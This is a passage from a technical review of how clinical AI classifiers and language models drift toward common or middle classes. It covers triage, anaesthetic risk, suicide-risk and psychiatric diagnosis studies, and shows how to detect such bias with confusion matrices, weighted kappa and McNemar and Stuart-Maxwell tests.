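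Xu, Janizek and colleagues suggest that the models can apply a group's rate only if they can recognise the group. All three models identified skin type accurately without examples, but they could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray only somewhat better than chance. If this explanation is right, newer models that recognise groups better will be more prone to the effect.

Making malignancy equally common in both groups of examples did not remove all differences between patient groups. GPT-4o still called about 10 percentage points more lesions malignant in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin, although it had shown almost no such gap without examples. Gemini kept most of the roughly 20-point gap it had without examples. Adding examples also raised GPT-4o's F1 for patients with dark skin and lowered it for those with light skin, whichever group the examples came from, which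 label counts can't explain.

The skin test set contained only 26 malignant lesions. The researchers also put several test images into each prompt, so some answers may have depended on neighbouring images, as answers did on neighbouring texts in Xie and Alanwar's experiment.

### Why the two findings differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured bias. Xu, Janizek and colleagues tracked the share of positive predictions as the proportion of positive examples in the prompt rose. Reif and Schwartz measured how unevenly a model treated the two labels, whichever label it favoured, and averaged this over prompts skewed in both directions.

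This averaging can hide a steady shift. Suppose a model labels 70% of cases positive when both the prompt and the test cases are balanced. A prompt skewed toward positive raises the share to 80%, and one skewed toward negative lowers it to 60%. These shares are 30 and 10 points from an even split, an average of 20, the same as with the balanced prompt. The average starts to grow only once the shift is larger than the model's original preference. A linear effect would then look like no effect until the skew became extreme, which is the pattern Reif and Schwartz found.

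How much such averaging could hide depends on the measure. One of their measures divides the spread in accuracy between classes by overall accuracy. In a related test with eight demonstrations, it averaged 0.69 for the base version of Llama-2 7B. In a balanced two-class task with 55% accuracy, a value of 0.69 would mean recalls of about 93% and 17%, so even large shifts in the labels could cancel out. Their other measure, the distance of the average probabilities from an even split, was only 0.077, so averaging could hide shifts of up to about 8 percentage points in a typical task.

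The tasks may matter too. Base rates can influence a prediction much more when a skin lesion is doubtful than when the sentiment of a sentence is obvious, as it often is. Neither study tested models from 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Similar past cases as demonstrations

Some systems search past records for the cases most like the new one and use them as demonstrations, as Zhao and colleagues did for retinopathy. This reduces the skew, since a very sick patient should match other very sick patients, but it does not remove it.

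Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of an outcome in a hospital where the average risk is 5%, and the system retrieves five past patients who also had a 20% risk. There is a 33% chance that none of the five had the outcome, and only a 6% chance that most of them did. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, any patient with a risk above 9.1% should be classified as high risk, including this one. But a model that follows the most common label among the retrieved cases would classify this patient as low risk 94% of the time.

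The search may also match notes on the wrong features. Hospital notes often follow templates, so the most similar note may come from the same department or author rather than from a patient with a similar risk.

*Learn to Select* (2025) proposes a second step for selecting examples. After a search for similar texts, a small fine-tuned model estimates how likely each label is for the new case and for every candidate, and the method gives priority to candidates whose estimates resemble those of the new case. If the small model were trained on skewed records, its estimates would reflect that skew, and so would the chosen examples.

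*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) instead uses equal numbers of examples for each answer, so that label frequency can't explain any improvement. This is sound for an experiment, but in a clinic it would suggest to the model that half the patients are ill. Neither paper tested retrieval from imbalanced patient records.

### How fine-tuning moves the decision boundary

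Fine-tuning builds the skew into the weights. For each training record, the model gives the correct label some probability, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss:

average loss = −(1/N) × sum of log P(correct label)

If 5% of patients are high risk, 19 of every 20 terms in the training loss come from low-risk patients. A model that starts by giving every patient a 50% risk has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If it lowers its estimate to 5% for everyone, without learning anything about individual patients, the loss falls to 0.20. Learning the class frequencies alone achieves 71% of the possible reduction in loss. The frequencies are also the easiest thing to learn, because nearly every record pushes the estimate in the same direction. A model that learns nothing more has collapsed to one class, so it labels every patient low risk and ranks patients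 no better than chance.

With more training, a model learns to tell patients apart, but its probabilities still include the class frequencies:

odds of high risk = [p / (1−p)] × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a patient's findings are among high-risk patients as among low-risk ones. A language model that outputs the more probable label applies a 50% cut-off, or odds of 1, so it labels a patient high risk only if the likelihood ratio is greater than (1−p)/p, where p is the share of high-risk patients in the training data. This threshold is 1 with balanced training data, 19 if 5% of the patients are high risk, and 50 if there are 50 low-risk patients for each high-risk one.

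Imbalanced training data has a large effect on sensitivity. A model trained on balanced data might have a sensitivity and specificity of 76%, with scores that follow bell curves of equal spread in the two classes. If 5% of the training patients were high risk instead, its sensitivity would fall to 8% and its specificity would rise to 99.7%. Its AUROC would be 0.84 in both cases.

Such a model has learned the task, although it looks as if it has collapsed. Its probabilities are right for a population with 5% high-risk patients, and a lower cut-off would recover most of the missed cases. Changing the cut-off can't help a model that gives every patient the same probability, but an evaluator who sees only the labels can't tell the two models apart.

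### A fine-tuned model for anaesthetic risk

Before an operation, anaesthetists rate a patient's health on the physical status scale of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). Its five main classes run from I, a healthy patient, to V, a patient not expected to survive without the operation. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to assign these classes from records at a hospital in Taiwan. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained the model for one pass through 17,143 records and tested it on 4,899.

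Class II made up 62.4% of patients and class III 32.8%, while classes I, IV and V made up 2.2%, 2.5% and 0.2%. The fine-tuned model was 78.0% accurate, compared with 62.4% for labeling every patient class II. Before fine-tuning, ClinicalBERT, a smaller medical model, evidently labeled every patient class II, since its accuracy was 62.4% and its MCC was 0.

The fine-tuned model misclassified all of the roughly 107 class I patients in the test set, almost always as class II. It also labelled most of the roughly 121 class IV patients, who have life-threatening disease, as class III. It overestimated the risk of the healthiest patients and underestimated that of some of the sickest because the common classes, II and III, lie between them.

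These failures show up in the low macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 scores across classes, which was 0.316. F1 scores of around 0.85 for class II and 0.70 for class III would fit the reported accuracy and account for almost all of that figure, so scores for the three rare classes would be close to zero. XGBoost, a conventional model based on decision trees, was more accurate at 81.5%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.348, so poor results on rare classes were not specific to the language model.

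Class II patients were 29 times as common as class I patients, so under the threshold formula, class I was the more probable label only if a patient's findings were more than 29 times as common in class I as in class II. Between classes IV and III, the factor was 13.

Chen and colleagues also ran a separate test on the 694 patients with the shortest records. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 87.9%, but its MCC fell from 0.533 to 0.297. The untuned ClinicalBERT reached 86.9% accuracy on the same patients, again with an MCC of 0, so about 87% of them must have been class II. The fine-tuned model beat this baseline by only one percentage point.

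Skewed training data is probably not the only cause. Anaesthetists often disagree about neighbouring classes, and the records may not show whether a disease constantly threatens life, the criterion for class IV. The researchers also recorded missing laboratory values as "normal", which may have contributed by making sick patients look healthier. Reweighting the classes and adding synthetic cases did not improve overall scores, which Chen and colleagues see as a sign that the boundaries between classes are inherently unclear. This is weak evidence, however, because overall scores can fall even when rare classes improve.

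### An experiment that varied the training ratio

The ASA study used one label distribution, so it can't show how errors change with the skew. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of positive to negative training cases from 50:1 to 1:50 and kept the test data balanced. One task was to predict depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and the other used a private critical-care dataset. They trained each method on 1,000 or 3,000 cases and pooled the results of three runs, which gave 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative test cases.

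The ten baseline methods include logistic regression, decision trees, XGBoost and several neural networks, but no language models. One of the neural networks, FT-Transformer, shares its basic architecture with language models but learns only from tables. The eleventh method, Medical Heuristic Learning (MHL), uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, only to write and revise a short program of rules. The finished program classifies the patients.

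The table compares XGBoost with MHL. Each cell gives sensitivity and then specificity, calculated from the pooled counts.

| Positive : negative in training | XGBoost, critical care (1,000 cases) | MHL, critical care (1,000 cases) | XGBoost, depression (3,000 cases) | MHL, depression (3,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1 | 100% / 1% | 79% / 43% | 100% / 0% | 92% / 10% |
| 10:1 | 97% / 26% | 78% / 46% | 100% / 1% | 94% / 10% |
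| 1:1 | 76% / 76% | 75% / 67% | 67% / 66% | 72% / 40% |
| 1:10 | 18% / 98% | 80% / 58% | 2% / 100% | 79% / 33% |
| 1:50 | 2% / 100% | 76% / 59% | 0% / 100% | 98% / 3% |

XGBoost and most of the other baselines tended to predict whichever class was more common in the training data. In most cases, they kept both sensitivity and specificity above 40% only when the ratio of positive to negative training cases was between 1:2 and 2:1. Tripling the training data did not reliably prevent this bias. CORELS, which learns lists of rules, was an exception. At 50:1, it labelled every test case negative, although nearly all its training cases were positive.

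The threshold formula accounts almost exactly for XGBoost's loss of sensitivity on the critical-care data. If only the boundary moves, sensitivity should fall from 76% with balanced training to 59% at 1:2, 33% at 1:5, 18% at 1:10 and 2% at 1:50. The observed values were 60%, 33%, 18% and 2%. The fit is looser when positive cases dominate: at 10:1, the formula gives a specificity of 18%, but the observed value was 26%. The close match when negative cases dominate suggests that XGBoost still ranked patients well and that a different cut-off would have recovered many of the missed cases. On the depression task, where the classes overlap more, the same shortage of positive cases reduced sensitivity further, to 2% at 1:10.

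A language model fine-tuned to predict labels minimises the same kind of loss, so skewed data should also pull it toward the common class. The size of the effect could differ because the model already has biases and medical knowledge before fine-tuning, but this experiment did not measure that.

MHL did much better on the critical-care data. At both 50:1 and 1:50, it was the only method to keep sensitivity and specificity above 40% with either amount of training data. But Xu, Yang and colleagues helped it by choosing the final version of each program on balanced validation data and by instructing the language model not to write rules that put nearly everyone in one class.

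On the depression task with 3,000 training cases, MHL became strongly biased toward positive predictions. At a positive-to-negative ratio of 1:50, with only about 59 positive training cases, it labelled 98% of positive cases and 97% of negative cases as positive. This is the opposite of majority-class bias, because most training cases were negative.

The bias may come from the language model. With balanced training data, all seven model configurations tested produced rules with higher sensitivity than specificity on both tasks. GPT-5.5's rules for depression had 90% sensitivity and 19% specificity. In a worked example on the critical-care data, the first draft of the rules had about 95% sensitivity and 15% specificity, and later revisions corrected most of this imbalance. But a preference for positive labels can't be the whole explanation, because with 1,000 depression cases at the same 1:50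 ratio, MHL had 38% sensitivity and 75% specificity.

### Patient groups that differ from the rest of the data

Training data can also contain few patients from some groups. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three smaller clinical language models to assign diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. By similarity to the "majority class", they mean similarity to the larger groups of patients, not to the most common label.

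A group's size did not predict how well the models did on it. Patients aged 90 and over made up 3.3% of the data, yet the best model, Clinical Longformer, had an F1 of 74% for them, compared with 71% overall. Patients aged 18–29 made up 7.5%, but the model's F1 for them was 59%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the oldest patients have much the same diagnoses as those aged 50–89, who make up most of the data.

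To test this, they calculated how far each group's average set of codes was from that of the whole dataset. This distance had a correlation of −0.97 with macro-F1, so groups with unusual diagnoses had much lower scores. Group size had a correlation of 0.37 with macro-F1, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that similarity to the majority may matter more than a group's share of the data.

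The correlation probably overstates the relationship. The groups overlap, since each patient is counted once by sex, once by age and so on. The group aged 18–29 is also an extreme outlier, with a distance of 0.357, while the next largest is 0.095. When Jones and colleagues split patients by ethnicity and sex together, they found no significant correlation on any measure.

Some of the gap may also arise because F1 depends on prevalence and young patients tend to have fewer diagnoses. In the main results table, patients aged 18–29 have the highest AUROC of any age group, although the article's text describes it as the lowest. If the table is right, the model ranked their codes well but assigned too few of them. Its recall was 37% for these patients and 71% for those aged 90 and over.

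## More than two classes: severity scales and rare diagnoses

When classes form a scale, such as five levels of urgency, errors differ in direction and size. Overtriage gives a patient a more urgent level than the reference label, and undertriage gives a less urgent one. Treating a level 1 patient as level 2 may delay care by a few minutes, but the longer delay from treating the same patient as level 4 may be fatal. A model can also avoid the ends of the scale, as the fine-tuned ASA model did when it put nearly every patient in class II or III.

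The ends of a scale limit which errors are possible. A model can't overtriage a patient at the most urgent level or undertriage one at the least urgent. A test with many very sick patients will therefore tend to show undertriage, and one with many mild cases will tend to show overtriage.

### Measuring agreement on an ordered scale

Exact agreement is the share of patients for whom the model's level matches the reference label. Within-one-level agreement also accepts the neighbouring levels. Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa by making larger errors count for more. In the usual quadratic version, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one:

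weighted kappa = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared distance between the model's level and the reference level. D_chance is the expected value of that average if the model's levels are shuffled randomly among the patients. It equals the variance of the reference levels plus the variance of the model's levels plus the squared difference between their means. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from shuffling.

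Within-one-level agreement is a poor measure of performance when most patients are near the middle of the scale. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) reports Emergency Severity Index levels for MIMIC-IV-ED, a US database of 425,087 emergency visits. Of these visits, 5.7% are at level 1, 32.8% at level 2, 53.0% at level 3, 6.7% at level 4 and 0.3% at level 5. The table shows 1,000 visits in these proportions and the labels of two hypothetical models: Model C, which assigns level 3 to every visit, and Model D, which uses the records but makes many mistakes.

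| True level | C: level 3 | D: level 1 | D: level 2 | D: level 3 | D: level 4 | D: level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (58 visits) | 58 | 42 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (333 visits) | 333 | 50 | 223 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 (538 visits) | 538 | 40 | 170 | 260 | 60 | 8 |
| 4 (68 visits) | 68 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 5 |
| 5 (3 visits) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Models C and D have similar rates of agreement within one level (93.9% and 92.8% of patients) and exact agreement (53.8% and 56.0%). But model C undertriages 39.1% of patients, including all 58 at level 1, and its weighted kappa is 0. Model D undertriages 14.9% and overtriages 29.1%, and its weighted kappa is 0.51.

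Weighted kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how widely the reference levels vary. Suppose a model uses each level as often as the reference does, and its average squared error is 0.6. Its weighted kappa is 0.41 with the mix of patients in the table but 0.85 if all five levels are equally common. A study that balances its levels will therefore report a higher kappa for errors of the same size.

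### Triage of real emergency patients

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where emergency physicians had assigned the triage levels. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. On average, each model assigned more urgent levels than the physicians did, which the table shows as a negative shift.

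| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average shift in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians exactly far more often. Grok's average shift of 0.74 levels is larger than its error rate of 66%, so it must have moved some patients by two levels or more. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest shift but also the lowest kappa. It misclassified 60% of patients, so its overtriage and undertriage must have largely cancelled out. Nedos and colleagues report neither the share of patients at each level nor separate rates for the two errors, so their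 results can't be compared with a model that always answers level 3.

In the same prompt, the models also had to judge whether each patient needed admission to hospital. Although GPT-5 Instant overtriaged on average, it identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted, with a specificity of about 85%. Qwen identified about 79%, with a specificity of about 57%. The direction of a model's bias on one clinical question may therefore not carry over to another question about the same patients.

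*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested three Claude models from 2024 on 2,000 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED. Most cases were triage level 3, followed by level 2, with fewer at levels 1 and 4 and none at level 5. The study reports exact accuracy and a "range" accuracy that also accepts predictions one level too urgent. The difference between the two is the share of patients a model overtriaged by one level.

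Given symptoms and vital signs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct triage level for 64.4% of patients and a level one step too urgent for 18.0%. The remaining 17.6% were undertriaged, or overtriaged by at least two levels. For Claude 3 Haiku, the shares were 59%, 7% and 34%. Gaber and colleagues write that the models' errors were usually one level too urgent, but by these figures that is true only of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which they made up just over half of the errors.

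A model can also score well on range accuracy without reading the records. If it assigned level 2 to everyone, it would be correct under this rule for every patient at level 2 or 3. It would score about 87% on MIMIC-IV-ED as a whole, while the best model in the study scored 82.8%. The study's 2,000 cases aren't a random sample of the database, because Gaber and colleagues required a discharge note and excluded patients who had died, but levels 2 and 3 dominate in the sample too.

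Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used transcripts of 1,057 real conversations between nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals. They excluded patients at the two most urgent levels because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment. The models had to separate level 3, which the study calls urgent, from levels 4 and 5. Nurses had rated 72.0% of the patients urgent. The table gives the results for prompts without examples. The first three columns of figures are recalculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. Both error rates are shares of all patients.

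| Model | Labelled urgent | Undertriage | Overtriage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 7% | 21% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 13% | 16% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58% | 26% | 12% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 23% | 3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 8% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 44% | 8% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 64% | 9% | 26.9% |

Five of the seven models undertriaged more patients than they overtriaged. Labeling every patient urgent would give an accuracy of 72.0%, nearly as high as the best model's, and an F1 of 0.837, higher than any model's.

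Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt with one example for each level and advice to avoid undertriage when in doubt. They report that this improved most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed almost the same, at 73.5%, and its F1 rose from 0.788 to 0.829. But it now labelled 83% of patients urgent, its specificity fell from 89% to 33%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.61.

In a Hong Kong study, DeepSeek-V3 overtriaged patients much more often than it undertriaged them. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave the model the triage notes of 236 patients, whose reference levels came from a panel of senior nurses, and then merged the five levels into three groups. By the panel's labels, 46 patients needed immediate care, 82 were urgent and 108 were not urgent. The published precision and recall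 imply that the model's counts were 86, 68 and 82. It overtriaged 28.8% of patients and undertriaged 1.7%.

On the full five-level scale, the model's weighted kappa was 0.801, although it chose the correct level in only 54.2% of cases. The wide spread of cases helps explain the high kappa. Wong and Wong oversampled patients from the rare levels, and the variance of their reference levels is about twice that in MIMIC-IV-ED.

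The clearest sign of predictions clustering in the middle levels comes from Albalawi and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in these triage studies, though no longer current. They drew 200 cases from each of the five levels and gave the model vital signs, age, sex, pain score and main complaint. It correctly labelled 9.5% of patients at level 1, 53.5% at level 2, 63.5% at level 3, 70.5% at level 4 and 12.0% at level 5. All 274 errors at levels 1 and 2 were undertriage and all 176 at level 5 were overtriage, although the overall rates were similar, at 31.6% for undertriage and 26.6% for overtriage.

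A test with the usual mix of patients would largely have hidden this failure. With the level distribution of MIMIC-IV-ED and the same recall at each level, GPT-5.2's exact agreement would rise from 41.8% to about 57%, mainly because levels 1 and 5 would make up only 6% of the patients.

### ChatGPT Health and the direction of triage errors

These results seem to conflict with the test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in which the service undertriaged about 52% of emergencies. Part of the conflict arises because the 52% is a share of emergencies, while most triage studies report errors as a share of all patients. Only 64 of the 576 case variants that Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reanalysed were clear emergencies. The service missed about 33 of these, and if its false-alarm rate of about 10% applies to the other 512 variants, it raised about 51 false alarms. As a share of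 all cases, it would have overtriaged more often than it undertriaged, though the missed emergencies were far more dangerous. Conversely, GPT-5.2's undertriage rate rises from 31.6% to 68.5% when only patients at levels 1 and 2 are counted.

Case selection can also affect whether models underestimate or overestimate risk more often. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to sort 30 fictional patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Ten of the models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. But 12 of the patients were in the highest class, where any error is an underestimate, and only 5 were in the lowest.

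The cardiovascular models also had trouble calculating SCORE2, a risk score that the prompt required without giving its formula. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues calculated the score themselves from the values the models had extracted, weighted kappa was between 0.85 and 0.90 in the 20 cases where the score applied, compared with 0.69 for the best model's own classes across all 30 cases. The models had read the records correctly, so much of their underestimation probably came from failed calculation rather than a general lean toward low risk.

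Some apparent overtriage may be correct, because the nurse's reference label can be wrong. When emergency physicians reviewed 50 of the Korean cases, they disagreed with the nurses on four, and each time they chose a more urgent level. Wong and Wong compared triage levels with the later outcomes of 226 of their patients and found that plain DeepSeek-V3 was more cautious than the nurses. Of the 130 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or a hospital stay, the model put 8 in the non-urgent group, while the nurses had put 13 there. The model also gave an urgent or immediate level to 30 of the 96 patients with a mild course, compared with 18 for the nurses.

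The information in the prompt can cause errors in either direction. Lee and colleagues examined 62 cases that their three best models all got wrong in the same way. The models overtriaged 26 cases, half of them because a patient with a minor injury mentioned pain or bleeding. They undertriaged the other 36. Twelve of these patients had been referred from another clinic or hospital, but the transcripts didn't include the reason for the referral.

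Albalawi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a conversation between nurse and patient to GPT-5.2's prompt. Undertriage fell from 31.6% to 6.4%, and recall at level 1 rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. However, GPT-4.1 had written these conversations from each patient's record and true triage level, following instructions that described how patients at each level behave, from barely responsive at level 1 to seeking reassurance at level 5. The conversations may therefore have revealed the correct level, so the experiment can't show how much real conversations would help.

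Differences between models also account for much of the disagreement. In the Korean study, the share of patients labelled urgent ranged from 18% to 87% across models given the same transcripts and prompt. In the reanalysis of the ChatGPT Health cases, newer models caught nearly all the emergencies, so the cases can't explain why ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies. The service's undisclosed instructions or the wording of the researchers' question may have played a part.

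### Suicide risk on a four-level scale

Undertriage was severe in the suicide-risk study, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, and the scoring method helps explain why. The study used 100 chats from a German crisis line for young people, 25 at each of four risk levels. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open-weight model, answered yes or no to 16 questions about risk factors, and the total points determined the risk level. Five of the factors, including hopelessness and suicide plans, are worth three points each. The two middle levels span only three or four points, so missing one of these five factors can lower a person's level.

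Without examples, the model recognised only 4% of the suicide plans that experts had noted. It recognised nearly all the low-risk chats but only 25% of the moderate-risk, 5% of the high-risk and 6% of the very-high-risk chats. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that it labelled about 60 of the 100 chats low risk and only one or two very high risk.

When the prompt included examples of each risk factor, recall was much more even, at 50%, 42%, 48% and 31% from the lowest level to the highest. The model now predicted the middle levels too often, labelling about 70 chats moderate or high when only 50 belonged there. Balanced accuracy for the low-risk level against all others was 0.71 with both prompts. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 49% without the examples, compared with 50% and 92% with them. Balanced accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the share of higher-risk people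 labelled low risk fell from 51% to 8%.

### Rare diagnoses and three kinds of average

Diagnoses have no natural order, so direction and distance no longer apply. The main difficulty is summarising many classes of very different sizes in one number. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on the admission records of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China. They sorted the diagnoses into ten International Classification of Diseases groups, F0 to F9. Mood disorders (F3) made up 36.7% of cases, and developmental disorders such as autism (F8) made up 0.1%, or eight patients.

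GPT-4.0 identified all eight F8 patients, a recall of 1.00, but its precision was 0.308, so it must have used the label about 26 times, 18 of them wrongly. These 18 errors involve under 0.2% of all patients and hardly affect accuracy, but they lower the F1 for F8 to 0.471. The recall is also very uncertain because there are only eight cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 100%.

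How much a group like F8 affects the overall score depends on the type of average:

macro F1 = (sum of the F1 scores of all classes) / (number of classes)

weighted F1 = sum over classes of (share of patients in the class × F1 of the class)

micro F1 = (correct labels in all classes) / (number of patients)

Micro F1 equals accuracy when every patient has exactly one true label and is assigned exactly one. A macro average gives F8 the same weight as mood disorders, so each F8 patient counts about 456 times as much as each patient with a mood disorder. In a weighted average, F8 has less than a thousandth of the total weight. A model that diagnosed everyone with a mood disorder would have a micro F1 of 0.37, a weighted F1 of 0.20 and a macro F1 of 0.05.

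Sun and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.881 for GPT-4.0, counting partly correct diagnoses as correct. The model's macro F1 was 0.655 with class F8 and 0.821 without it. They attribute the gap to F8 being tiny and unstable, but F8 can't have caused most of it. The ten published scores in the third column of figures, which include F8, average 0.786 rather than 0.655.

| Model | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 as published | Macro F1 over the ten groups | Macro F1 without F8 |
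|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 0.881 | 0.655 | 0.786 | 0.821 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.873 | 0.712 | 0.783 | 0.806 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.849 | 0.410 | 0.697 | 0.745 |

The published macro F1 for GPT-4.0 equals the sum of its F1 scores for the ten diagnostic groups divided by 12 instead of 10. The divisor is 11 for GLM-4-Plus and 17 for GPT-3.5. The likely explanation is that the models sometimes gave diagnoses outside the ten groups, and the software counted each extra label as another class with a score of zero. The error changes the ranking, since GLM-4-Plus clearly leads GPT-4.0 on the published macro F1 but is marginally behind it when the scores are averaged over the ten groups. Readers therefore need to know which classes were included to interpret a macro average.

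GPT-4.0's precision and recall for each group imply that it overused two rare groups besides F8, so it did not simply favour common diagnoses. It diagnosed personality disorders (F6) in about 112 patients when 86 had them, and disorders in the group that includes eating disorders (F5) in about 91 when 70 had them. The largest shortfall was in behavioural disorders that begin in childhood (F9), which it diagnosed in about 391 patients when 635 had them. Sun and colleagues found that most of the false F8 diagnoses were in F9 patients, but those 18 diagnoses can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

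## How to detect a class bias

An evaluator can detect most class biases from a confusion matrix, which requires only the true and assigned labels of each case. Finding the cause of a bias takes experiments that change the test set, the record or the prompt.

### Four checks on the labels

The simplest check compares the share of patients a model assigns to each class with the share who belong to it. If a model labels 30% of patients high risk when 10% are, it overpredicts high risk by 20 percentage points. The difference shows the direction and size of the bias on that test set, but not whether the model labeled the right patients. Llama 4 would have passed this check in the bleeding study, although it identified only about a third of the high-risk patients. Replies without a usable label should be counted separately, because counting them all as low risk would show a bias toward low risk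 that the model doesn't have.

The next step is to calculate recall for each class. With k classes, random labels give an average recall of 1/k, and a higher average means the labels carry some information about the patients. But when a model gives every patient the same label, only its probabilities can show whether it has learned nothing or just has a badly placed cut-off.

Reif and Schwartz recommend examining both probabilities and labels, since a bias can be visible in one but not the other. For example, a model that gives "yes" an average probability of 55% looks almost neutral, but if the probability is above 50% for every case, it always answers "yes".

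Comparing a model's accuracy with the majority-class baseline shows whether a model that ignored the records could have scored as well. The comparison is better for judging the accuracy figure than for judging the model, because a useful screening test can score below the baseline.

The last check is a significance test. In a two-class task, the number of patients a model labels high risk exceeds the true number by its false alarms minus its missed cases. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain that difference:

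McNemar statistic = (false alarms − missed cases)² / (false alarms + missed cases)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. When there are few errors, an exact version of the test treats each error as a coin toss between a false alarm and a missed case. In the coronary study, GPT raised nine false alarms and missed one case among 30 patients. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven only 2.1% of the time, so this small study is evidence that GPT overpredicted disease, though it doesn't show by how much.

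In large samples, by contrast, even a small bias can be statistically significant. With 600 false alarms and 500 missed cases among 10,000 patients, the statistic is 9.1 and p is about 0.003, yet the predicted share of positive cases is only one percentage point too high. The test also ignores correct labels, so it can't measure skill.

For more than two classes, the Stuart-Maxwell test compares all the shares at once:

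Stuart-Maxwell statistic = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

The vector d lists the predicted count minus the true count for every class but one, which the evaluator leaves out because the differences sum to zero. V is the estimated covariance matrix of those differences. Its diagonal entry for each class is the predicted count plus the true count, minus twice the number of cases the model correctly assigned to that class. Its entry for two different classes is the negative of the number of cases the model confused between them, in either direction. The evaluator compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

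The Stuart-Maxwell test covers all categories together, so a significant result doesn't show which class is responsible. *Neurosurgical literature classification*, which compared three automated methods of sorting research papers against trainee surgeons' labels, therefore also used McNemar's test on each category separately.

### Two models with the same surplus of high-risk labels

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are high risk and that two hypothetical models, E and F, each label 300 patients high risk.

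| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients labelled high risk | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Low-risk patients labelled high risk | 210 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Share labelled high risk (true share 10%) | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy (majority-class baseline 90%) | 78% | 66% |
| McNemar statistic | 182 | 118 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Models E and F have the same surplus of high-risk labels, are both less accurate than the baseline, and both fail McNemar's test by a wide margin. They differ only in recall. Model E gives the high-risk label to 90% of high-risk patients and 23% of low-risk patients, while model F gives it to 30% of each class, as random labeling would.

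Model E's problem is mostly its cut-off. If its scores follow bell curves of equal spread in the two classes, it would still find about 61 of the true cases with a cut-off that labelled only 100 patients high risk. If model F's scores are as uninformative as its labels, it would find about 10 true cases when labelling the same number of patients high risk.

### Five chatbots with a favourite answer

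In *Classification Performance of General-Purpose Multimodal AI Chatbots Versus Expert Radiologists*, Erturk, Yelken Kendirci and colleagues (2026) applied most of these checks to dental scans. They asked five consumer chatbots to classify 114 impacted wisdom teeth by the direction each tooth points. Two radiologists supplied the reference labels from the same images. The radiologists agreed on 80.7% of the teeth, and the senior one decided the rest.

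The most common class, horizontal, made up 40.4% of the teeth. ChatGPT was 41.2% accurate, Copilot 30.7%, and Gemini, Perplexity and Grok 24.6% each, so none was clearly better than always answering "horizontal". Balanced accuracy was at most 23.8%, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five classes present. The Stuart-Maxwell test gave p < 0.001 for every service.

The predicted shares explain these scores. Every service except ChatGPT called between 105 and 111 of the teeth mesioangular (tilted forward), when only 28 were. Labeling every tooth mesioangular would be 24.6% accurate. This isn't majority-class bias, because mesioangular wasn't the most common class in the sample.

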